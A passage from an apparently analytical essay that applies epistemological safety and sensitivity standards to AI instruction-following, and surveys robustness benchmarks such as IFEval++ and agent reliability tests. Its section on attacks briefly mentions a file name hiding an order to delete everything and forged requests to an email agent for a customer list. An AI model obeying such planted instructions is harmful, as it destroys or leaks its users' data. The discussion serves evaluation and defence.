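Neither sensitivity nor safety shows whether compliance comes from the model or the filter. Customers could get identical replies in every situation, nearby or remote, from a model that never needs the filter and from one that often breaks the instruction but has a filter that catches every violation. Both conditions compare only the instruction with the final response, so the two deployments must get the same result on each. The company could distinguish them by counting how often the filter intervenes.

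### Complying because of the instruction

Under a rival standard, compliance is reliable only if the system complies because of the instruction, and not because of a habit, a helper or a coincidence.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew a similar distinction about people (explained in Hass 2017, *The Methods of Normativity*). A person conforms to a reason by doing what it requires, whatever their motive, but complies with it only if they act for that reason. Someone who refrains from killing because murder is immoral conforms to the law against homicide, but they comply with it only if they refrain because it is the law. In Raz's terms, then, satisfying an instruction for whatever reason is only conformity. Conformity is often enough. Hunger is a reason to eat, and Raz, in *Reason, Reasons & Normativity*, points to animals that eat when hungry although they have no faculty of reason.

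Some requests require the system not to act merely because it was instructed to. Hass mentions a promise to look after someone out of love. A person who looks after them because of the promise has not kept it. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant for its honest opinion of a poem wants the request to prompt an answer but not to determine the opinion.

Sosa's later theory of knowledge has the same structure. He calls a success apt if it results from the performer's competence. In his example, an archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the target. The success is not apt, because the arrow does not hit the target as a result of the archer's skill. Virtue epistemologists such as Sosa hold that a person knows something when their belief is true because of their ability. The meeting-room agent resembles the archer, with two software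 faults in place of the gusts.

It is hard to say what "because of" means in such definitions. Carter explains that the philosopher John Greco requires ability to be the most salient part of the causal explanation. In Temp's case the helper is more salient than any ability, and in Roddy's case the strange arrangement of dog and sheep is. But Greco accepts that salience depends partly on people's interests and on what is normal. A user might say the agent booked 3:00 because someone asked for 3:00, while an engineer looking for clock errors might say it did so because two faults cancelled out. A developer would need a standard that didn't depend on who wanted the explanation.

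Lucky surroundings cause a different problem. Pritchard imagines an archer called Archie who picks one target from a row and hits it, unaware that force fields protect all the others. Archie's skill explains the hit. By the same reasoning, Henry's eyesight explains his true belief about the barn, yet most people deny that he knows it is a barn. Pritchard therefore requires safety as well as a weaker link to ability, in which the person's success need only be due to their ability to a significant degree. Combining the two also makes sense for instructions, since an agent could open the right file because its user asked for it, yet could easily have opened the wrong one.

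Vandenburgh's own proposal, causal safety, replaces salience with a model of causes and errors. Let S mean that there is a sheep and A that there appears to be one. Let U mean that something else, such as a rock, produces the appearance, and U′ that something prevents a real sheep from being seen. Then:

A = (S and not U′) or U

A belief is causally safe if it is true in every alternative that has the same evidence and contains only errors that are likely or that actually occurred. The belief of the person looking at the rock fails this test because the error, U, actually occurred, and the rock could be there without a sheep in the field. How hard it would have been for the sheep to leave doesn't matter. Henry's belief also fails, because fakes are so common in his district that the error is likely.

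Vandenburgh does not apply causal safety to instructions, but it can be adapted by holding the instruction fixed and requiring compliance in each alternative. The room-booking agent made two errors, using the wrong time zone and the wrong clock. In one alternative, it makes the first error but has a working clock, and the user gets a room at 2:00. The agent therefore fails, even if both faults are permanent and it passes every ordinary form of safety. The summariser that halves every limit and then doubles its length fails for the same reason. The summariser that follows limits correctly but displays them wrongly passes, because it keeps to the limit with or without the display fault. Global safety could not distinguish these two summarisers.

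But to apply this test, we have to know which parts of a system are errors. Many good programs contain steps that cancel, such as one that compresses a file and a later one that restores it, and removing either would ruin the result. We wouldn't call such a program lucky, because its designers meant the steps to work together. The calendar tool's fault is an error because its makers meant it to keep the right time. In a language model, training produces most of the internal steps, and often nobody knows what a given step is for.

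### Looking for the reason inside the system

The rival standard would be valuable to a company about to change its system. If a model withholds addresses because of its instruction, it should keep doing so after the company removes the filter, but it won't if only the filter was blocking them. Sensitivity and safety can't show in advance which will happen, because they hold the method fixed.

It is hard to find out why a system complied. Hass thinks this is a serious problem even for people, since Raz's requirement depends on inner motives that others cannot observe, and argues that the requirement is implausible. Engineers have some advantages over judges. They can switch off the filter in a test copy, or correct the clock and see whether the agent still books the right room. These tests work best when the suspect part is separate from the rest of the system, which it may not be inside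 a single neural network.

Researchers can also examine which inputs influenced a particular output, but the results are easy to misread. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) describes a model that has to identify whether x is 0 or 1. The model also receives an irrelevant input, y, which is 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if z is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

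| x | y | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

To turn this into a case about instructions, let x be 1 when the user asks for a table, y be 1 when the user says "please", and the output be 1 when the model writes a table. The model writes a table exactly when the user asks for one, so it is strongly sensitive and passes every form of safety. Yet when both inputs are 1, an analysis of what influenced the output could reasonably list "please" as well as the request. Vandenburgh concludes that such an analysis gives only defeasible evidence of a fault, meaning that further facts can overturn it.

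The rival standard can reasonably require that the instruction be enough to produce the response without the other influence. The model in this example meets that requirement, since z is already 1 when x is 1 and y is 0. Requiring the instruction to be the only influence would be too strict, because the model would then fail despite never making a mistake.

The influence of "please" could still matter if a developer later raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1.1, because the model would then write tables only for users who asked politely. The developer could not predict this from the model's earlier record, but would know to check for it from the analysis that listed "please."

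## What makes another situation relevantly similar

Whether a system meets the safety standard depends on *N*, the set of nearby situations, and each example so far has stipulated what belongs in it. For instance, the fixed-length summariser meets every version of safety in the office where the form never changes, but only one version in the office where users type their own limits. Sensitivity requires only a ranking of situations from closest to furthest, whereas safety also requires a cut-off for what counts as nearby.

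### Attempts to define closeness

Some possibilities are clearly closer than others. The Philosophers' Magazine contrasts an old car breaking down, which would take only one worn part failing, with the writer winning the 100 metres at the next Olympics. It is hard to say which possibilities between these extremes count as close. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson thinks we should not expect a precise answer, because "knowledge" and "reliable" are vague too.

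Williamson also makes closeness depend partly on judgements about knowledge, so a critic cannot refute the theory by first establishing that an error was close and then showing that the person knew anyway. Whiting (2018), in *Knowledge, justification, and (a sort of) safe belief*, agrees that this circularity need not be vicious, and suggests that context determines how close a situation must be to count. But a circular account is no use as a test. If evaluators had to decide whether a system follows instructions reliably before they could say which situations were nearby, they would have no reason to examine those situations.

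3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions* summarises the philosopher John Hawthorne's survey of attempts to define closeness independently. On one definition, a possibility is close if it has a real chance of happening. But the past is now fixed, so beliefs about it become safe too easily, while tiny chances of disaster make beliefs about the future unsafe. The problem with the future has already come up for models that sample their output. The problem with the past also arises for instructions. Once a user has typed "100", there is no longer any chance that they typed "50", so the fixed-length program would count as safe.

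Defining closeness by ordinary danger has a different fault. Suppose someone believes a lion won't hurt them, but doesn't know that it is glued to the floor. They are in no danger, yet their belief still seems unsafe. Overall similarity doesn't settle the matter either, because tiny physical changes can have very different results, so too many errors count as close. Hawthorne suggests treating safety as a model in the economist's sense, a simplification built for a purpose. This is good advice for instructions, since evaluators can choose *N* to suit the use they have in mind, as long as they state their choice.

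Judging safety and sensitivity can require considering situations that differ before the request is made, so these standards should not simply use Lewis's ranking, which keeps history the same up to that moment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sally, who sees red shoes under red lights in a showroom. If the shop could easily have put out white shoes instead, she doesn't know that the shoes are red, even though the change would have had to happen before she arrived. Similarly, if a colleague could easily have rearranged a company's folders last night, that possibility matters when judging whether an agent reliably found the right file this morning.

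### How broadly to describe the method

Every definition of safety also holds the system's method fixed, and there are many ways to describe a method. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) raises this difficulty for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In the paper's example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The events in Smith's brain happened only once, so we can call them reliable only as an example of some repeatable type of process. But they belong to endlessly many types, including seeing, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). These types differ greatly in reliability, so reliabilism doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified until someone chooses a type.

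Williamson acknowledges that safety faces the same problem. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone looks at a pencil on a desk and slowly backs away until it is a blur. If looking from close up and looking from across the room are the same method, the person doesn't know it is a pencil even while standing at the desk, because from further away they could have taken it for a pen. Williamson avoids this result by describing methods narrowly, so that looking from across the room is a different method.

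A language model might lose track of an instruction as the document below it gets longer. If reading a document counts as one method whatever its length, failures at 500 pages could undermine the model's success at two pages. But if each length is a different method, a failure at 500 pages never counts against a success at 499.

Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a general rule instead of picking a type case by case, to give plausible verdicts, and to avoid building the verdict into the description. A reliabilist could say that there are only two types of process, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". That would give sensible verdicts, but they would depend entirely on the evidence rather than on reliability. An engineer who described a program's method as "reading the instruction correctly" would likewise be building the verdict into the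 description.

The earlier rule for software holds the program and its settings fixed and lets the rest vary. Developers can apply it without knowing whether the system complied, so it avoids such cheating. The rule doesn't determine whether a 500-page document is nearby for someone who has only used two-page ones, but it makes the answer depend only on *N*.

### Distance between images and distance between situations

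Vandenburgh's *Machine Learning and Knowledge* applies safety to the outputs of machine-learning models. The main example is a model that diagnoses Covid from chest x-rays. Its training images of patients with and without Covid came from separate collections, which also differed in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. The model learned to use these differences and did extremely well in tests.

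Vandenburgh argues that a hospital should trust a model only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. A good record is not enough, because a model that hardly ever reports a disease found in two per cent of patients will nearly always be right. Knowledge requires safety, so the diagnosis must also be true in similar situations where the model gives the same diagnosis. This requirement is the counterpart of same-response safety for instructions. If *d* measures the distance between situations, the situations similar to *w* are those *w*′ for which *d*(*w*, *w*′) < ε, for some small ε.

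Vandenburgh uses two cases to show that the average difference between the pixels of two x-rays doesn't measure how far apart the situations are. In the first, if a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, the situation would have been almost the same, but the pixels could be very different. (A computer stores an x-ray as a grid of numbers. If a striped row with the values 0, 9, 0, 9 moves one place, it becomes 9, 0, 9, 0, so every value changes as much as it can.) In the second, a hacker breaks into the hospital's records and makes a healthy patient's x-ray look exactly like that of a patient with Covid. The distance between the images is zero, but the situations are far apart because many facts would have to change to turn one into the other.

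An order to transfer money may read the same whether the finance director or an intruder typed it, but only the director's order is a valid instruction.

Vandenburgh suggests using probability instead, treating each patient as a random draw from the people who come to this particular hospital. A possibility is nearby if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. For example, the Covid model might be unable to tell Covid from SARS, and report Covid for every patient who has either disease and for nobody else. The figures below are invented, since Vandenburgh gives none.

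| | Ordinary hospital | Hospital with a SARS outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with Covid | 500 | 500 |
| Patients with SARS | 1 | 100 |
| Patients with neither | 9,499 | 9,400 |
| Patients the model gets right | 99.99% | 99% |
| Covid diagnoses that are really SARS | 1 in 501 (0.2%) | 100 in 600 (16.7%) |

If the threshold is five per cent, SARS is a nearby possibility only in the hospital with the outbreak. Every Covid diagnosis there is unsafe, even for patients who do have Covid, because any of them could easily have been a SARS patient with the same result. The model is still right for 99 per cent of patients. Vandenburgh compares this to Henry's barn, where the fake barns in the district undermine a belief about a real barn.

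With *s* SARS patients, the probability that a Covid diagnosis is really SARS is *s*/(500 + *s*), which passes five per cent when the 27th arrives. Any sharp threshold will have some odd effect like this, where one more admission makes 500 correct diagnoses unsafe. A worse problem is that the verdict depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If the 100 SARS patients came from four towns, 25 from each, then the probability that a patient has SARS and comes from a particular town is only 4.2 per cent. Counted separately, none of the four possibilities is nearby. We therefore need a rule for grouping possibilities, and choosing one raises much the same difficulty as choosing a type of process for Smith's belief.

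In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) rejects the whole approach, along with the reading of "safe" as "at small risk", and accepts that people can sometimes know things that were objectively improbable. Vandenburgh's causal safety has a similar consequence even though it uses a threshold, because it applies the threshold to each possible error separately. Suppose fifty guests have said they will come to your party, and each independently has a ten per cent chance of not turning up. If ten per cent is below the threshold, your belief that all fifty will come can be causally safe, although the chance that they all will is about half a per cent.

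### Robustness to a stated range of changes

Engineers usually discuss these matters under the name of robustness. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that calling a model robust means little until someone specifies four things. The target is what should stay stable, and the modifier is what changes. The domain is the range of changes, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* over a domain *D*, with tolerance α, when

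for every *m* in *D*, *d*(*T*, *T* given do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ α.

Here *d* measures how far the target has moved, and do(*M* = *m*) means setting *M* to the value *m* rather than merely observing that value. For example, the target might be a Covid model's accuracy, the modifier the x-ray machine, the domain a hospital's three machines, and the tolerance a loss of two percentage points. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They think a universal domain generally makes little sense, because every model does badly on some distribution of data.

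Safety can be stated in these terms, with compliance as the target, the situation as the modifier, *N* as the domain and zero as the tolerance. The target must be compliance rather than the response, because a response can be robust when it should change. The fixed-length program is flawed because the length of its summaries is perfectly robust to changes in the limit. Freiesleben and Grote call robustness trivial when, as with this program's summary length, the modifier doesn't affect the target.

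A program's compliance rate can also be stable but low. If a program follows 40 per cent of instructions in every situation, its compliance rate is perfectly robust, so Freiesleben and Grote consider robustness worth analysing only in models that already do well under their training conditions.

### Five ways to choose the range

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Delete the files in Drafts older than 30 days", and it deletes the right twelve files. An evaluator who wants to know whether it could easily have failed might choose the nearby situations in any of these ways:

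| Measure | A situation *w* is nearby if |
|---|---|
| Distance | *d*(@, *w*) < ε, where *d* compares the inputs as data |
| Meaning | the request in *w* means the same as the actual request |
| Probability | *w* is of a kind whose probability in expected use is above a threshold τ |
| Intervention | *w* results from setting one factor to a new value in a chosen range and leaving alone whatever that factor doesn't affect |
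| Harm | *P*(*w*) × *H*(*w*) > κ, where *P* is probability, *H* is the harm if the agent failed there, and κ is a cut-off |

The distance between two texts could be the number of characters that someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. A single edit can turn "Delete" into "Delte", which should make no difference, or "30 days" into "3 days", which should make a large one. "Remove everything in Drafts that is more than 30 days old" means the same as the original instruction but is over a dozen edits away from it. A distance ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of the original, therefore includes both typing errors and instructions with a different meaning, but leaves out ordinary rewordings.

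Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that distance balls have a deeper problem. Suppose the user sets the age with a slider from 0 to 100 days, and one of the files is 50 days old. At 30 days, the agent deletes that file. If we require the agent to do the same thing at any two settings less than two days apart, it must also delete the file at 31 days, then at 32, and so on up to 100, where it should have kept it. Only an agent that ignores the slider can meet this requirement. In general, if small steps through realistic inputs connect any input to any other, a behaviour that is robust in this sense occurs on every input or on none.

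Judging compliance instead of a fixed behaviour lets the agent respond to the slider. But if every act of compliance had to be safe, the same chain would require an agent that complied at one setting to comply at all of them. An agent that complies at only some settings must therefore have some unsafe successes next to its failures. That seems right, and it doesn't make its other successes unsafe. As Whiting says in discussing safe beliefs, the nearby shops may have milk even if the shops near those shops don't.

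Hornischer also considers letting the radius of the ball shrink near such a boundary, so that each input needs only some safe distance, however small. Suppose a neural network reports a stop sign whenever its score is above 0.9. If an image scores 0.9001, a small enough change to the image will leave the score above 0.9, because such networks normally respond continuously to their inputs. This standard is therefore too easy to meet, since every classifier of this kind would count as robust, however it was trained.

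For prompts to language models, Hornischer suggests that "relevantly similar" could mean synonymous. The evaluator would reword the request as "Clear out anything in Drafts that is over 30 days old" and check that the agent deletes the same twelve files. Some benchmarks work this way. A default complier can pass this test, as it did with the phone contracts. The evaluator can also easily change the meaning by accident. On 1 March in a non-leap year, a file from 31 January is 29 days old, so it is "over a month old" but not "over 30 days old". A series of such slips could turn "brief" into "fairly brief", then "not too long", and eventually "fairly long", with each step looking harmless.

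To use probability, the evaluator needs to know who will use the agent. Suppose each user has a personal Drafts folder, the company has a shared one, and the agent always takes "Drafts" to mean the personal folder. If users mean the personal folder in 500 requests a month and the shared folder in one, the agent is like the Covid model in the ordinary hospital. Suppose the company then takes over a firm whose staff use the shared folder, and users now mean that folder in 100 requests a month. The agent is now like the Covid model in the outbreak. Its responses to the original 500 requests lose same-response safety, although neither the agent nor those requests have changed. This measure is weak because it relies on a forecast of use, which a takeover can make wrong.

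Hornischer instead applies a threshold to the total probability of all situations where the system behaves as required, rather than selecting which possibilities count and allowing no failures among them. For example, a language model asked for an interesting fact about Paris mentions Paris robustly if the probability that its answer mentions Paris is above, say, 0.7. This avoids the problem with the four towns, because dividing up the failures doesn't change their total probability.

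But a probabilistic standard has odd results too. Hornischer notes that a behaviour can be probable without occurring, so a model might count as "robustly" mentioning Paris even when its answer doesn't mention it. A model can also pass each of two requirements but fail the combination. If a summariser keeps to the word limit with probability 0.8 and leaves out names with probability 0.8, and these are independent, it does both with probability 0.64, which may be too low to pass.

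Changing a single factor is the best way to find out what a system relies on. In an example of Vandenburgh's, a model may have learned to recognise gulls by the water behind them, so a tester puts a warbler in front of the same water to see whether the model calls it a gull. The file agent might have learned that names beginning with "old" usually belong to old files. To check, the evaluator gives a new file such a name, without altering its date, and sees whether the agent deletes it. To test sensitivity, the evaluator can also change only the number of days.

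This procedure can produce situations that would hardly ever happen. Vandenburgh concedes that animals and their backgrounds are not really independent, and a warbler on open water may be a remote possibility. The procedure can also miss failures that need two changes at once. An agent might cope with a misleading name or a folder of 10,000 files, but not with both at once.

Freiesleben and Grote let the stakes determine how much change to tolerate, but not which situations to consider. Weighting by harm extends their idea to the choice of situations. Suppose that in one run out of 20 the storage system leaves an old file off its list, so the agent fails to delete it, costing £1. In one run out of 10,000, the system lists the contents of the Contracts folder under Drafts, and the agent would delete them, costing £100,000. The expected losses are 5p and £10 per run. If the cut-off is an expected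 loss of £1, only the loss of the contracts counts as nearby, whereas a probability threshold of one per cent would count only the missed file.

Harm is a sensible guide to what to test, but if nearness depends on harm, it no longer measures how easily the agent could have failed. If the contracts were worth £1,000 instead, the expected loss would be 10p and that failure would no longer count as nearby, although it would be just as likely. People also disagree about how bad an outcome is, and any failure becomes nearby if someone considers it bad enough. It is clearer to report probability and harm separately and use their product only to set priorities.

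### Shifts that keep the instruction and shifts that change it

The takeover that brought in users of the shared folder is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it is used in. Researchers write *X* for the input and *Y* for the right answer, and classify shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *P*(*X*) changes, but *P*(*Y* | *X*), the probability of each answer for a given input, stays the same. In a label shift, some answers become right more often and others less often. The link between inputs and answers can also change. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that learned from 2020 data to treat a dry cough and loss of smell as signs of Covid. By the end of 2022, newer variants caused these symptoms less often.

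Other names describe a shift's cause. Natural shifts result from changes in the surroundings, such as new cameras or different patients. In an adversarial shift, someone alters the inputs to cause errors. In a model-induced shift, people change their behaviour because of the model, as when loan applicants make small transactions to raise their credit scores.

These categories overlap, and none of them separates the instruction from the rest of the input. For the file agent, each can leave the instruction alone or change it:

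| Shift | Instruction stays the same | Instruction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Users store more videos and fewer documents | More users ask for 7 days instead of 30 |
| Label | More folders contain nothing old, so the agent should more often delete nothing | More users want files archived instead of deleted |
| Link between input and answer | The storage system starts listing when a file was last opened instead of when it was made | "Drafts" comes to mean the shared folder |
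| Adversarial | Someone hides an order to delete everything in a file's name | A fraudster persuades a manager to request the wrong folder |
| Model-induced | Users rename files to protect them from the agent | Users begin adding "but ask me first" |

A shift in the situation tests same-instruction safety if the instruction stays the same, and bears on sensitivity and global safety if the instruction changes. The change in what "Drafts" means is the easiest to misclassify, because the wording of the request stays the same even though the instruction has changed. A tester who reuses last year's prompts and answers would mark the agent correct for deleting files from the wrong folder.

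### Whether attacks are nearby

Vandenburgh argues that a model does not have to resist every possible attack to be safe. Human judgement can't resist every deception either. A zookeeper could disguise mules as zebras well enough to fool visitors, and a good liar can deceive almost anyone, but visitors to ordinary zoos still know they are looking at zebras. Such deceptions are possible but remote unless someone is attempting them. A hospital could therefore make its model's diagnoses safe by keeping attackers away from its records, without changing the model.

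But an attack may change very little. Hornischer mentions that a small sticker on a stop sign can make a model classify it as a speed limit sign, and Vandenburgh cites research in which altering one pixel changed a classifier's answer. If closeness is distance between images, these inputs are extremely close to the originals. The hacked x-ray is a good reply, though, because it shows that images can be identical while the situations that produced them are far apart. So the closeness of the stop sign case depends on how easily someone could have put the sticker there.

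A better argument for counting attacks as relevantly similar situations is that attackers search for failures. Ordinary users might type a strange phrase once in a billion requests, but an attacker who knows that the phrase makes an agent leak data will type it on purpose. Freiesleben and Grote add that an attacker only needs to be able to send inputs to the model, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. A system's past failure rate is therefore poor evidence of how often it will fail once someone has published a way to break it.

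Vandenburgh's threshold can take this into account, because it uses the probability of an attack where the system is used. Suppose a company tells its email agent to send the customer list only when the sales director asks for it, and the agent can't tell the director's messages from good forgeries. If the director asks 200 times a month and one forgery arrives, 1 in 201 of the requests is forged, or about 0.5 per cent. If attackers start sending 50 forgeries a month, 50 in 250 are forged, or 20 per cent. With a five per cent threshold, the agent then lacks same-response safety even when the director really did ask. Vandenburgh also allows that some systems may need to resist attacks in general. Systems that read social media posts are an example, since nobody can secure the posts against manipulation and the people behind bots have good reason to develop better attacks.

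Which situations count as relevantly similar also depends on the period we consider. Suppose an agent reads 200 emails a day, and one email in 10,000 contains an attack that would work on it. For any single email, an attack is a remote possibility. Over 250 working days, the agent reads 50,000 emails, and if the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 per cent.

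It is less clear whose emails to count. In defending causal safety, Vandenburgh discusses a clock that an enemy nearly always tampers with but happens to leave alone today. Someone who reads the clock today seems to know the time, and Vandenburgh explains this by calculating the probability of tampering across all the clocks in the area, where it is low. By the same reasoning, if a criminal gang singled out one company and left its neighbours alone, an attack on that company would count as improbable. That is the wrong result for anyone deciding whether to rely on the company's agent. The company should estimate the chance of an attack on its own agent, using whatever it knows about who might want its customer list.

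## Tests that keep the instruction and vary the rest

Once an evaluator has chosen a range of nearby situations, the most direct test of same-instruction safety is to give the system one instruction in many of them and see whether it ever fails. To test the agent that deletes old files from Drafts, the evaluator could reword the request, put a long email thread in front of it, make the storage tool return dates in another format, or run the request again with a new random seed. The instruction is always to delete files older than 30 days, and the agent passes only if it deletes the right files every time.

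### Ten versions of each request

IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, is a standard test of instruction-following. It has 541 prompts, each with a task and one or more requirements that a short program can check. There are 25 kinds of requirement, such as writing at least 400 words, using no commas, or answering in JSON, a common data format. The program does not check the quality of the content. OpenAI's GPT-5 passes 95.9 per cent of the prompts.

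Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether models keep such scores when the prompts change slightly. They built a new benchmark, IFEval++, by adding nine "cousin prompts" for each of the 541 originals, three for each of three kinds of change. One original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

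| Change | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Asks for a "blog-style article" of at least 400 words | At least 400 words |
| Distractor | Adds that paragraphs should have one blank line between them | At least 400 words |
| Reconfiguration | Asks for around 450 words | Around 450 words |

Some requirements, such as answering in JSON, have no number or keyword to change. For these, reconfiguring a prompt means changing the task while keeping the requirement.

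A language model wrote the cousin prompts, so Dong and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to check them for faults. They gave it each prompt with the marking program's code and told it to flag anything that might not match. When they tested this checker on deliberately damaged prompts, it caught 898 out of 900, and then 2,997 out of a further 3,000. They also repaired some of the original prompts. One required the letter "o" at least six times, while the marking program accepted only answers with fewer than six. Another required the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and also to avoid commas.

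The score for a case with *k* prompts, counting the original, is

reliable@*k* = 1 if the model passes all *k* prompts, and 0 otherwise.

A model's overall score is the average over the 541 cases. Reliable@1 is ordinary IFEval accuracy. Reliable@10 counts a case as passed only if the model passes the original and all nine cousins, so it can never be higher than reliable@1.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. GPT-5 was the most reliable, but its score fell from 95.9 per cent on the originals to 78.4 on all ten prompts. The best open model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 92.1 to 71.0, and the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 58.0 to 22.2. Models' rankings on the originals did not always match their rankings on all ten prompts. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, ranked 17th among the open models on the originals but seventh on all ten prompts.

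Some requirements were much more fragile than others. When a model had to succeed on all ten prompts rather than one, the average success rate across six leading models fell only from 99.1 to 96.0 per cent for including a title, but from 79.7 to 38.7 per cent for writing entirely in capitals.

### What the ten prompts hold fixed

The reliable@10 score mixes two conditions, because some cousins keep the instruction and others change it. Dong and colleagues also report results separately for each kind of change. For the middle three columns below, a model had to pass the original and three cousins of one kind.

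| Model | Original | Rewordings | Distractors | Reconfigurations | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Rewordings come closest to testing same-instruction safety. GPT-5 passed 95.9 per cent of the original prompts, but it passed both the original and all three rewordings in only 90.4 per cent of cases. So in about 6 per cent of the cases where it complied with the original, it failed at least one rewording. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, the figure is 21 per cent. An ordinary benchmark would have counted all of these cases as full successes.

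A distractor adds a second requirement to the current instruction, but the marking program doesn't check whether the model meets that requirement. A model could ignore every distractor and lose no marks. This part of the benchmark is therefore useful for measuring whether an extra requirement disrupts compliance with the first, but it doesn't measure whether the model follows both.

Reconfigured prompts usually change the instruction, so they test global safety. They also test sensitivity, but only when the new requirement is contrary to the old one. A program that always wrote 900 words would satisfy "at least 400" and fail "around 450", but one that always wrote 450 words would pass both. If the ten JSON prompts had no other requirements, a program that always answered in JSON would pass them all, because the reconfiguration there changes only the task. Other benchmarks, such as Inverse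 IFEval, use instructions that go against what a model usually does. Reliable@10 therefore measures global safety on a small sample of instructions that resemble the original.

A pilot experiment by Dong and colleagues shows how much compliance can vary even among such similar prompts. They turned 48 IFEval prompts about word counts into templates and filled each with every combination of "at least", "at most" or "around" and a multiple of ten from 50 to 800, which made 3 × 76 × 48 = 10,944 prompts. The success rate of the model they tested, Qwen3-8B, jumped up and down as the number changed, most of all for "around". Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail.

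That last result is surprising because the model could have complied with the second request by repeating its first answer, since any text within a 600-word limit is also within a 610-word limit. The model failed because it changed a response it didn't need to change. A test of sensitivity would not detect this fault, because the new limit was not a contrary instruction.

### Where the failures fall

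Suppose a benchmark has ten variants of each task, and a model complies with 95 per cent of the prompts. The share of tasks on which it never fails depends on how the failures are spread across tasks.

If a model has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each prompt, it passes all ten variants of a task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If it instead fails every variant of 5 per cent of the tasks and no other prompts, it passes all ten variants of the other 95 per cent.

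Independence is not even the worst case. A failure rate of 5 per cent means half a failure per task on average, so if no task has more than one failure, half the tasks have one and the score is 50 per cent. In general, if a model's average success over *k* variants is *a*, then

1 − *k*(1 − *a*) ≤ share of tasks with no failures ≤ *a*.

(If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero.) Average accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a model that might fail on any task from one that fails only on a particular 5 per cent of tasks. A developer could make the second model dependable by identifying those tasks and not using it for them.

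Comparing reliable@*k* with an older measure, pass^*k*, can show how failures are spread in practice. Pass^*k* is the share of tasks that a system completes on all *k* runs of the same prompt, whereas pass@*k* requires only one success in *k* runs. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^*k* with τ-bench, which tests how agents handle customers' requests. Dong and colleagues ran each IFEval prompt ten times at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). The third column below is the accuracy raised to the tenth power, which is roughly the share of prompts that would pass all ten runs if failures were independent.

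| Model | Original prompt, once | If failures were independent | Original prompt, ten times | Ten cousin prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 43.9 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 26.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 20.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 4.3 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

Every model did far better than it would have if its failures were independent, so its failures cluster on certain tasks. The comparison is rough because the single attempt used no random sampling and the cousins may be harder than the originals, but the gaps are too large for these problems to explain.

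Changing the prompt also exposed many failures that repeating it did not. Llama-3.3-70B completed 85.6 per cent of the tasks on all ten attempts when the prompt stayed the same, but only 71.0 per cent when the prompt varied. An evaluator who only reran the same prompts would have overestimated how safe the model's compliance was.

The text around a request also affects how reliably models follow it. Developers often place a standing message, called a system prompt, before the user's request. When Dong and colleagues used the system prompt to give models a persona, reliable@10 fell by up to 8.2 per cent. A system prompt that urged the model to follow instructions carefully did not help.

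Developers can also use random variation to improve reliability, but only for requirements that a program can check. They generate several responses to each request and return one that passes. With just three samples per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B on all ten cousins. As with the filter that blocks home addresses, the reliability comes from the model and the checking program together.

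### Agents that do the same task again

An agent can fail in more ways than a chatbot, because its tools can break or return data in an unfamiliar form. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each task, made its tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2, and changed the names and formats that the tools used.

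For repeated runs, they define outcome consistency over *T* tasks as

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²,

where *p*ₜ is the share of runs of task *t* that succeed. A task that the agent completes five times out of five scores 1. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. But no successes at all also score 1, because (0 − 1)² = 1. Rabanser and colleagues did this on purpose, since they wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy. An agent that always fails in the same way is easier to debug and to guard against than one that fails unpredictably. It obviously has no same-instruction safety, though, so a high *C* is no evidence of safety unless *p*ₜ is high as well.

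Their measure of robustness to paraphrase is a ratio of accuracies:

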